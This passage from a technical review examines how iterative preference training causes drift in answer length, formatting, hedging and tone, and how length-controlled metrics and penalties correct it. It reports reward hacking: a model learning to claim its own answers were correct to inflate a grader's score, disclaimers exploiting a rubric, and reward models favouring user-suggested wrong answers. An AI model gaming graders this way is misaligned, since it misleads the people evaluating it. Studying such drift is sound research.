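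A judge can also encourage hedging. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a grading rubric that gave 8.4% of its weight to safety items, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider. A model can satisfy such an item by adding a standard disclaimer to every answer. The survey presents this as a way to exploit the rubric but does not count disclaimers over training. Whether caveats become more or less common probably depends on what the developer asks the judge to reward.

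The evidence on vagueness comes only from judges, which favour vague answers more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with questions mostly about language-processing research, where a reader would normally want specific answers. They suggest that annotators penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. A hedge also makes an answer harder to prove wrong, but it makes the uncertainty explicit, and reward models penalize it. A policy that learned both preferences would write answers that sound certain but commit to little. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train policies with these judges, so this remains a prediction.

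### Flattery, self-praise and other habits of tone

Judges can reward agreement with the user even when they would otherwise pick the right answer. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, this led it to favour the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a newer one from the Allen Institute for AI still reached 58%. Like the earlier evidence, this result is about judges and does not show how flattery changes over rounds.

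The change in self-praise during training is better documented. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports on models trained by online reinforcement learning, with a language model grading their science answers against a rubric. One model had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubrics. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly described its own answers as correct, complete or compliant with the requirements. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers.

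The grader had been rewarding these claims. When the researchers told the same grader to ignore them in the flagged answers, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model started from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides a student model on answers the student writes. Only 1.7% of its answers contained such phrases at step 600, and its score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. So the same kind of training can produce very different drift depending on the habits a model starts with.

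*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracks broader traits, such as a blissful tone, over repeated training cycles. The traits often grew under DPO but rarely did under supervised fine-tuning, which fits Geng and colleagues' finding that DPO extrapolates from differences between paired responses. In the DPO examples, sentences had become very short and repetitive by the fourth cycle, so a stronger tone did not mean longer sentences.

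### Overused words and punctuation

The most detailed account of a verbal habit growing across releases is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase continued with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or almost 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

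OpenAI found that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same tasks in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Mentions of these words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers in later supervised fine-tuning, which made the words even more common.

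The habit did not end immediately when OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4. Releases differ by more than a round of preference training, but this case includes a measured reward bias, growth during training and a route by which one model's outputs influenced the next.

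The evidence for most overused words comes from comparing models before and after training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and chat versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. The chat version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base version 0.6 times, an increase of more than 8,000%. That percentage is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice. The increase for "underscore" is more reliable, from 4.3 to 124.9 per million words, or from about 10 occurrences to 275.

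Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between abstracts of the same length with many or few of these words. People chose the version with more of them in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096. In the ideal version of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, even this small difference would multiply the odds of the style with more of these words over the other by 2.6 after one round, and by about 18 after three rounds with a moving reference.

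People don't always like such words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants slightly preferred abstracts without them, possibly because they already associated "delve" with AI. In the later experiment, Juzek and Ward removed texts that contained the best-known examples, which may explain the different result. Annotators who favour a word at first may stop favouring it once they recognize it as a habit of chatbots.

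Training can also remove a habit entirely. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words in text from GPT-4.1 and 9.09 in text from Claude Opus 4.6, but none in text from Meta's Llama chat models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words, so they disappeared during Meta's later training. The paper attributes this to human feedback, although supervised fine-tuning could also be responsible.

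Further rounds could strengthen or remove the stock openings, such as "Sure, here are", that a model learned in supervised fine-tuning. The direction may depend on the choice of judge, since judges disagreed about these openings in Zhang and colleagues' controlled pairs.

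## How can drift be told apart from improvement?

In Zhang and colleagues' three-round experiment, bold text, lists and win rates all increased. The added structure may have made the answers more useful, or the judge may have favored structure regardless of usefulness. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by comparing answers of similar length and by correcting the win rate statistically.

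### What a longer answer adds

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide what a judge responds to into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts an answer regardless of its length, and it depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it with conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is proportional to the sum of the two:

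$$Q(y \mid x) \propto D(y \mid x) + H(y \mid x).$$

To test the first part, they changed GPT-4's answers in ways that kept information mass about the same. Pasting an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the result won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. To test the second part, they asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers and compared them with its ordinary ones. The concise answers won 16.0% of the time and the detailed ones 65.8%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

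When 25 participants voted on the same answers, they mostly agreed with GPT-4. The concise answers won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%. Participants disliked the short answers even more than GPT-4 did, so at least some of the preference for length in this test reflected a preference for content.

The split between desirability and information mass is less useful for measuring drift. Entropy measures how varied a text is, regardless of whether the reader needs it, so a policy can increase its information mass by padding its answers with new but irrelevant facts. Hu and colleagues would count the irrelevance as lower desirability, but they don't measure desirability separately, so they can't check this.

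### Comparing answers of the same length

The proposed AdapAlpaca evaluation avoids this problem by comparing answers of similar length. In standard AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers average 364 words, however long the test answers are. For AdapAlpaca, the same model wrote five reference answers per prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. Each test answer is compared with the reference from its own band.

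Hu and colleagues used both versions to test Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO.

| Model size | Words before DPO | Words after DPO | Gain with the standard reference (points) | Gain with matched lengths (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 | 283 | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 | 277 | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 | 267 | 8.33 | 6.96 |

DPO improved all three models even with lengths matched, but by less. It multiplied the 7B model's odds of winning by 2.4 on the standard test and by 1.6 on the matched one. Across the three models, 53% to 67% of the gain remains on a log-odds scale, which allows for different starting win rates, so length may account for between a third and almost half of the apparent improvement. In percentage points, 68% to 84% of the gain remains, but this probably understates the role of length because the models started with higher win rates on the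 matched test (5.84% against 3.60% for the 7B model).

Length matching is also only approximate. Answers of 210 and 390 words are compared with the same reference, so a policy can still benefit from writing longer answers within a band. GPT-4 may also write worse answers when it has to hit a word count, which would make the references in some bands easier to beat than others.

### The length-controlled win rate

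AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled win rate needs only one reference answer per prompt. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, start from the judge's existing decisions and fit a logistic regression to predict them. For a model $m$ and a fixed opponent, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to prompt $x$ is

$$p_m(x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\big(\Delta_x / s_m\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi_m \gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

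The first term, $\theta_m$, is the model's general strength relative to the opponent. In the second, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the opponent's, $s_m$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $\phi_m$ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. The third term accounts for prompt difficulty, where $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty for the opponent, estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard, and $\psi_m$ is how much that difficulty matters for this model.

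If both answers had the same length, $\Delta_x$ would be 0 and the length term would vanish. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains over all prompts:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m + \psi_m\gamma_x)\big].$$

Suppose the regression predicts a 50% chance of winning on some prompt, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and $\phi_m = 1$. The length term is then $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. A 50% prediction means the three terms sum to 0, so the other two sum to −0.76. Without the length term, the predicted chance of winning falls to 32%.

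Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its length-controlled rate from 25.3% to 30.3%. That increase could come from remaining length bias or from the value of the extra detail.

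The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. *RainbowPO* (2024), a later paper on preference optimization, gives the first figure as 0.93, but the original paper has 0.94 throughout. The increase narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). It is also weak evidence for comparing rounds, because the 38 models range from very weak to very strong, whereas two successive rounds of one policy may differ by only a point or two.

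### Where the regression can go wrong

Length correction removes whatever goes along with length, including useful content. Hu and colleagues compared the scores for GPT-4's concise and detailed answers with their participants' votes. The concise answers had a win rate of 10.8% in the votes, 16.0% in the raw scores, and 35.2% after length correction. Hu and colleagues take the gap between the votes and the corrected rate as evidence of a fundamental problem with the metric. But the two needn't agree, because people voted on the answers as written, while the corrected rate estimates what would happen at equal length. The gap does mean that a low corrected rate can't show that the extra text was padding.

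The regression also has difficulty with extreme lengths. It learns $\phi_m$ by comparing prompts on which the model's answer was longer or shorter relative to the opponent's. If a policy has drifted so far that nearly all its answers are much longer, the length term is close to its maximum on every prompt, and the regression can't distinguish it from $\theta_m$. Dubois and colleagues also penalize large values of $\phi_m$, so the regression would tend to attribute the effect of length to the model.

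The penalty is meant to stop a trick in which a developer cuts almost all answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that beat the opponent at a similar length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness. The trick raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty, and to 12.2% with it.

Hu and colleagues' length bands suggest how the metric behaves when lengths hardly overlap. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the answers in the table, and each is compared with the model's own ordinary answer.

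| Band (words) | Average words | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The correction removes most of the effect of length up to 800 words. In the last band, the raw rate falls by 4 points and the controlled rate by 18. Some of that fall may reflect worse answers, since Hu and colleagues say that excessive length makes answers less consistent. But such a large drop suggests that the estimate becomes unreliable once a model's answers are far longer than the opponent's.

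### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Length correction also leaves formatting in the score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Li and colleagues' post on Chatbot Arena, extends the regression to lists, headers and bold text. Arena already ranked models with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the extension only adds terms:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(u_A - u_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalized}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right).$$

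Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $f_{k,A}$ and $f_{k,B}$ are the amounts of trait $k$ in their answers, and $c_k$ is how much that trait sways voters. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but small between answers of 500 and 520. The ranking then uses only the strengths.

| Trait | Coefficient with all four traits | With formatting only | With length only |
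|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If the normalization gives each trait a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of votes, and an answer with one standard deviation more bold text wins 50.5%. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters when the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was due to the greater length of answers containing them.

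Controlling for all four traits moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one coefficient per trait from all models' votes together, so when a model's answers are always long, the effect of length is less likely to be mistaken for the model's strength. But the votes are still observational, so if longer answers really are better, the regression underrates the models that write them.

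*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added controls for emojis and tone. Length remained by far the largest factor, with a coefficient of 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, and the number of emojis had almost no effect. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

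The Llama model had already caused a dispute. In a statement reproduced that month by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of its comparisons for public review and added the openly available version of the model. Style control seems to have adjusted for part of the effect of this tuning, although the drop in rank doesn't show how much of the model's appeal came from style.

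Arena still uses style control in 2026, publishing its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking returned to the formula without style control by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for votes collected in a new way. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the earlier turns of the conversation. A coefficient estimated in one setting may not hold in another, which is a reason not to copy Arena's coefficients into other evaluations. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for length and Markdown, as well as loading time.

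### A correction is not a penalty

A length-controlled win rate removes the advantage of longer answers but doesn't penalize them, so a model can double the length of its answers and still improve its score. Wang (2025) gives an example in *GIFT*. The method samples a group of answers to each prompt, as GRPO does, but trains the policy until its implicit rewards match the reward model's scores, after putting both on a common scale within the group. Wang divided the reward model's scores by the square root of the answer's length to counter length bias. But the implicit reward remained a sum over tokens, which Wang says favours longer answers.

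The table compares GIFT with GRPO on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Arena-Hard's score here has its own correction for style.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 1,989 | 29.1 | 30.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 2,203 | 38.3 | 35.3 | 3.2 |
| 7B, GIFT | 4,291 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 3.0 |
| 32B before training | 1,754 | 35.8 | 43.5 | 4.4 |
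| 32B, GRPO | 2,369 | 60.8 | 53.1 | 7.7 |
| 32B, GIFT | 3,327 | 78.5 | 61.4 | 15.3 |

Wang reports the lengths in tokens, but they are probably in characters, the unit AlpacaEval uses. Either way, the 7B model's answers were almost twice as long with GIFT as with GRPO.

Wang argues that the length-controlled scores confirm a gain in quality. This is plausible for the 32B model, which also scored twice as high on Arena-Hard with GIFT as with GRPO. For the 7B model, the evidence is mixed. GIFT's lead over GRPO shrinks from 34 points to 13 after length control and disappears on Arena-Hard, although the scores there are around 3, which leaves little room to see a difference. On seven other benchmarks, including truthfulness and science questions, the 7B model did slightly better with GIFT, but Wang notes that several of the gaps are within the noise of a single training run.

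Even if a model's answers are better at equal length, users may not want answers twice as long. Length-controlled win rate alone gives a developer no reason to prefer a shorter model, so a developer who picks checkpoints by it needs to track length separately.

### What to record after every round

A few easy measurements on fixed prompts can usually separate drift from improvement, though no single number can. The developer should take them before the first round and after each one, with the same sampling settings, token limit, opponent and evaluation judge. The judge should be a different model from the one that picks the training pairs, because otherwise the same bias affects both training and evaluation.

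The median shows the length of a typical answer and the 95th percentile shows the long tail, while an average combines the two. The share of truncated answers matters because a token limit can make growth appear to have stopped.

The length gap between chosen and rejected answers is measured on each round's new training pairs, not on the fixed prompts. It is the earliest warning in the log because it shows how much the pairs favor longer answers before the policy trains on them. It has to be measured again each round, since a judge that looks unbiased on old answers may be biased on the current policy's.

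Length correction does not adjust the score for formatting or hedging, so the developer can track these separately with markdown density and hedges per 100 words. When counting hedges, the developer should include only expressions of doubt and use the same extraction method each time.

Raw and length-controlled win rates are most informative together. If the raw rate rises and the controlled rate doesn't, length probably explains the gain. Liu and colleagues' unpenalized model, for example, ended with a 12-point gap between the two rates. A developer using private prompts can leave the instruction term out of the length-control regression, though the estimate will be less precise. It also helps to fit one length coefficient to the comparisons from all rounds, much as Arena does across models, because early rounds, whose answers are closer in length to the opponent's, help estimate the correction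 for later ones.

The last entry is accuracy on a task with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, where style can't raise the score. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between judges' preferences and progress on more concrete measures. Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to style, so it works as a check on the win rate but can't replace it.

### Reading the log: an invented example

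All the numbers in this table are invented. They assume 500 fixed prompts, 1,000 mathematics problems and a limit of about 1,365 words per answer.

| Measure (invented data) | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length (words) | 210 | 245 | 300 | 390 |
| 95th-percentile length (words) | 480 | 540 | 760 | 1,300 |
| Truncated answers (%) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
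| Length gap in the round's training pairs (words) | – | 20 | 45 | 95 |
| Markdown elements per 100 words | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 20 | 29 | 36 | 41 |
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 21 | 29 | 33 | 30 |
| Mathematics accuracy (%) | 62 | 66 | 66 | 62 |

Round 1 looks like improvement. Answers are 17% longer, but the controlled win rate rises almost as much as the raw one, accuracy rises by 4 points, and the style measures barely change.

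Round 2 is ambiguous. The 4-point rise in the controlled rate could come from better content or from formatting, since Markdown density has gone up by 69% and the controlled rate doesn't correct for it. Accuracy is flat, and the longest answers are growing faster than the typical one. The developer could use AdapAlpaca's method to sample several answers per prompt from the policies of rounds 1 and 2, then compare only pairs of similar length. Removing the Markdown from both answers before judging them would test whether formatting explains the rise. If round 2 still wins, the improvement is probably real.

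By round 3, drift outweighs improvement. The controlled win rate and accuracy have both fallen, but the raw win rate is at its highest, so a developer who looked only at the raw rate would release this model. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points and each accuracy of about 1.5, so neither fall would be convincing alone. Chance is a less likely explanation given the rest of the log, which shows that the length gap has more than doubled, one answer in 25 hits the token limit, and the 95th-percentile length has risen by 71% in one round.

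Between rounds 2 and 3, the model makes more mistakes but hedges less, a problem that neither win rate would reveal. To find out whether this matters, the developer can count hedges separately in right and wrong answers to the mathematics problems. If the hedges have disappeared from the wrong answers too, users have lost a useful warning.

Given these numbers, the developer should keep the round 2 model if it passes the matched comparison and the round 1 model if it doesn't. The growing length gap is also a reason for the developer to change how it selects training pairs before running another round.

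## How can length be held steady from round to round in iterative DPO?

A developer who sees the length gap growing can change how answers are paired, how they are scored, or how the loss treats their length. In experiments with small models and at most four rounds, pairing rules and loss penalties have each kept average length nearly constant from round to round. These corrections make answers much too short if they are set too strongly.

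### Choosing shorter winners and longer losers

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* changes only which answers form the training pair. It treats answers with similar scores as equally good and uses length to decide between them. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores among the answers to one prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The top tier contains every answer that scores at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$, and the bottom tier contains every answer that scores at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$. The chosen answer is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected answer is the longest in the bottom tier. With $\rho = 0$, this is the usual pairing of the best and worst answers.

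Suppose a judge scores seven answers 4.8, 4.6, 4.5, 4.0, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8, and their lengths are 2,600, 1,900, 2,300, 1,500, 2,100, 1,200 and 900 characters. (These numbers are invented.)

| $\rho$ | Top tier starts at | Bottom tier ends at | Chosen (score, length) | Rejected (score, length) | Length gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.8, 2,600 | 2.8, 900 | 1,700 | 2.0 |
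| 0.1 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.6, 1,900 | 3.0, 1,200 | 700 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0, 1,500 | 3.2, 2,100 | −600 | 0.8 |

At $\rho = 0.4$, the pair trains the policy to write shorter answers, but the gap in quality scores falls from 2.0 to 0.8. As long as $\rho$ is below 0.5, the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by at least $(1-2\rho)(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$. Above 0.5, the tiers overlap, and the chosen answer can score lower than the rejected one.

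The researchers ran four rounds on Llama 3 8B, once with their full method, which also trains the model as a judge, and once without that training. For the fourth round, they compared several settings, each starting from the same third-round model. A dash means they gave no win rate.

| Run | Setting in round 4 | Average length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
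| Without judge training | (after round 3) | 1,967 | 34.6 | 34.9 |
| | $\rho = 0$ | 2,063 | 36.1 | 34.7 |
| | $\rho = 0.1$ | 2,005 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| | $\rho = 0.3$ | 1,806 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| | No chosen answer over 2,500 characters | 1,982 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
| Full method | (after round 3) | 2,064 | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| | $\rho = 0$ | 2,212 | – | – |
| | $\rho = 0.3$ | 2,127 | – | – |
| | $\rho = 0.35$ | 2,067 | – | – |
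| | $\rho = 0.4$ | 2,003 | 39.5 | 39.4 |

A larger $\rho$ gave shorter answers in both runs, but the value needed to hold length steady differed. At $\rho = 0.3$, answers became 161 characters shorter in one run and 63 characters longer in the other. A developer therefore can't copy $\rho$ from another run, even one that used the same recipe.

The plain length filter kept answers short, but both of its win rates were below the third-round model's, and its length-controlled rate was the lowest of the fourth-round settings. One likely reason is that the filter discards prompts whose best answer needs to be long and still picks the remaining pairs by score alone. However, with 805 prompts, a win rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the filter's deficit of two or three points is weak evidence at best, and the differences among the values of $\rho$ could easily be due to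 chance.

The experiment is also an easy test of the tier rule, because answers grew little without it. With $\rho = 0$, they grew by only 5% and 7% in the fourth round, compared with 42% and 64% per round in Yuan and colleagues' original experiment. The conference version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that both runs used $\rho = 0$ and the 2,500-character filter in the first round. The run without judge training kept $\rho = 0$ for two more rounds, and its average length over the three rounds was 1,983, 1,940 and 1,967 characters. The tier rule can't explain that stability, because it was not yet in use. The full method used $\rho = 0.32$ in its second and third rounds, and its average length rose slowly from 1,949 to 2,001 and then 2,064 characters, until raising $\rho$ to 0.4 reversed the growth.

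Using the model as its own judge may have helped hold length steady. When the researchers instead used Starling-RM-34B, the reward model behind Liu and colleagues' fourfold growth in length, the length-controlled win rate after one round was 24.6% rather than 27.9%. They suspect that the reward model's length bias caused the difference.

### Subtracting length from the score

Chen and colleagues correct the score itself. They rank 16 answers per prompt by the implicit reward, written $\hat r$ here, and subtract a penalty for each character:

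$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|.$$

In each round, a random search sets $\alpha$ to the value that brings the average length gap across all the new pairs closest to zero. The search only re-ranks answers that the model has already written and scored, so it needs no extra training runs. In the first round, the search gave $\alpha = 0.023$, which changed the average gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

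On the seven invented answers, a penalty of 0.0005 points per character would choose the answer with a score of 4.6 and reject the one with 3.2. The tier rule picks the same pair at $\rho = 0.2$. But a penalty has no built-in limit on how far length can outweigh the score. At 0.0025 points per character, it would choose the answer the judge scored lowest, because that answer has only 900 characters.

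Chen and colleagues tested three penalties on Zephyr 7B, with and without replay. With replay, half of the training pairs came from the older UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows the results after one round. Before that round, the model's raw win rate was 10.7% and its length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

| Training pairs | $\alpha$ | Average length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
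|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 0 | 2,570 | 15.37 | 13.32 |
| New only | 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.31 | 18.88 |
| New only | 0.046 | 876 | 9.08 | 14.40 |
| Half new, half old | 0 | 2,600 | 19.08 | 15.92 |
| Half new, half old | 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.67 | 19.03 |
| Half new, half old | 0.046 | 1,185 | 10.80 | 14.91 |

The penalty that closed the length gap gave the best length-controlled win rate in both settings. Doubling it cut the average answer to 876 characters without replay and made the raw win rate lower than before training.

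Replay is meant to protect quality, since a model that trains only on its own rankings may forget what it learned from better data. Without a length penalty, replay raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.6 points but did not shorten answers, even though the old pairs had almost no average length gap. Diluting a biased set of pairs is therefore not a reliable way to slow growth. With the penalty, replay shortened answers but added only 0.15 points to the win rate. Old pairs also can't replace new ones. A second round on only old pairs reduced Zephyr's length-controlled win rate to below 5%, although a Llama 3 model trained the same way held steady.

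A length gap of zero may not be enough to stop growth over several rounds. Chen and colleagues' Llama 3 model started with a raw win rate 2.7 points below its length-controlled win rate. The raw rate was 0.7 points above the length-controlled rate after one round and 3.4 points above it after two. When the raw rate rises relative to the length-controlled rate, answers are usually getting longer relative to the opponent's. Pairs can teach a preference for length even when their average length gap is zero, as Moya and colleagues' analysis of leakage predicts. DPO can also lengthen answers by itself.

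One practical advantage of correcting the data is that the loss can stay as it is. Chen and colleagues trained on their first-round pairs with IPO and two other losses, and all three gave higher length-controlled win rates than they did with the old pairs.

### Adding a length term to the loss

Liu and colleagues leave the judge's pairs alone and put the length difference into the DPO loss, as Park and colleagues had done for a single round:

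$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big], \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Here $m$ is the preference margin and lengths are in tokens. The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign, because a long chosen answer makes the loss small before the policy has learned anything, which leaves less to gain from making that answer more likely.

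Each pair's effect on the policy update is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta m - \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|))$. At the start of a round $m = 0$, so with Liu and colleagues' setting of $\alpha = 0.02$, a pair whose answers are equally long has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.12 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter. If the chosen answer is 500 tokens longer, the weight is about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no effect on training.

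With a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, the policy learns as if the judge's reward were $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$. If the judge gives $b$ extra units of reward per token and the reference is updated every round, the ideal policy after $T$ rounds favours each extra token by a factor of $e^{T(b-\alpha)/\beta}$. A penalty that exactly matches the bias works for any number of rounds, but if it is too small or too large, the error accumulates just as the bias did. This is a reason to re-estimate the penalty each round.

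Liu and colleagues kept $\alpha$ fixed and used it only from the second round on. They saw no need for a penalty in the first round because most top models on AlpacaEval averaged around 2,000 characters. They therefore began holding length steady only after it had risen by half.

| Model | Average length | Length-controlled win rate (%) | School mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 17.7 | 72.0 |
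| Round 1, no penalty | 2,058 | 29.4 | 73.7 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 42.1 | 66.4 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.5 | 65.8 |

The penalized model's final length-controlled win rate was five points higher than the unpenalized model's. It also did better on MT-Bench (7.02 against 6.41) and Arena-Hard (20.7% against 18.1%), although a single round of ordinary DPO scored higher than both on Arena-Hard.

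Nearly all of the loss in mathematics accuracy came in the second round, which introduced the length penalty but was also the first to train on the model's own answers. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. A length penalty could plausibly discourage the model from writing out its working, but accuracy also fell in Wu and colleagues' DPO run, which had no penalty. Liu and colleagues point out that length and verbosity are different, and suggest replacing the length term with a reward model trained to recognize verbosity.

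How much a length term lowers the win rate can depend on the starting model. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares several losses on Arena-Hard after a single round of training. For a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, DPO gave a win rate of 38.5% and 921 tokens per answer, compared with 28.7% and 731 tokens with Park and colleagues' length term. For a model that had already been through full instruction training, the length term made almost no difference to either figure.

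### Learning the penalty from the votes

A developer can also fit the bias along with the policy during training. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) replaces the fixed length term with $\theta_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)$, where $\delta$ is 1 for an answer that has a given attribute and 0 for one that doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias toward the attribute. If the votes don't identify the annotators, a single shared $\theta$ replaces the individual biases.

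Ferrara and colleagues' method removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. They used 30,847 judgments by 227 people and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in its pair.

Removing half doesn't hold length steady, and the paper's theory shows that the votes alone aren't enough to determine how much to remove. Annotators' differences are visible in the votes, but if everyone favours long answers to the same degree, the votes look the same whether people share a bias or long answers really are better. Someone therefore has to choose how much to remove. By default, the method keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model. In iterative DPO with a moving reference, that would preserve any lengthening left over from the previous round.

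### Averaging over tokens

Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer. Length-normalized DPO takes their average:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If every token has a log-ratio of 0.01, summing the log-ratios gives a 300-token answer three times the reward of a 100-token answer, while averaging them gives both answers the same reward. Averaging also makes the reward smaller, so $\beta$ has to be much larger to compensate. A common choice is 5, which is equivalent to 0.1 in the standard loss for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

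SimPO, a related method from 2024, uses the average log-probability of the answer as its reward and also drops the reference model. A third variant, SamPO, keeps the sum over tokens but equalizes the number of terms. *Style-Debiased DPO* explains that SamPO randomly samples as many token positions from the longer answer as the shorter one has, and computes the loss from those.

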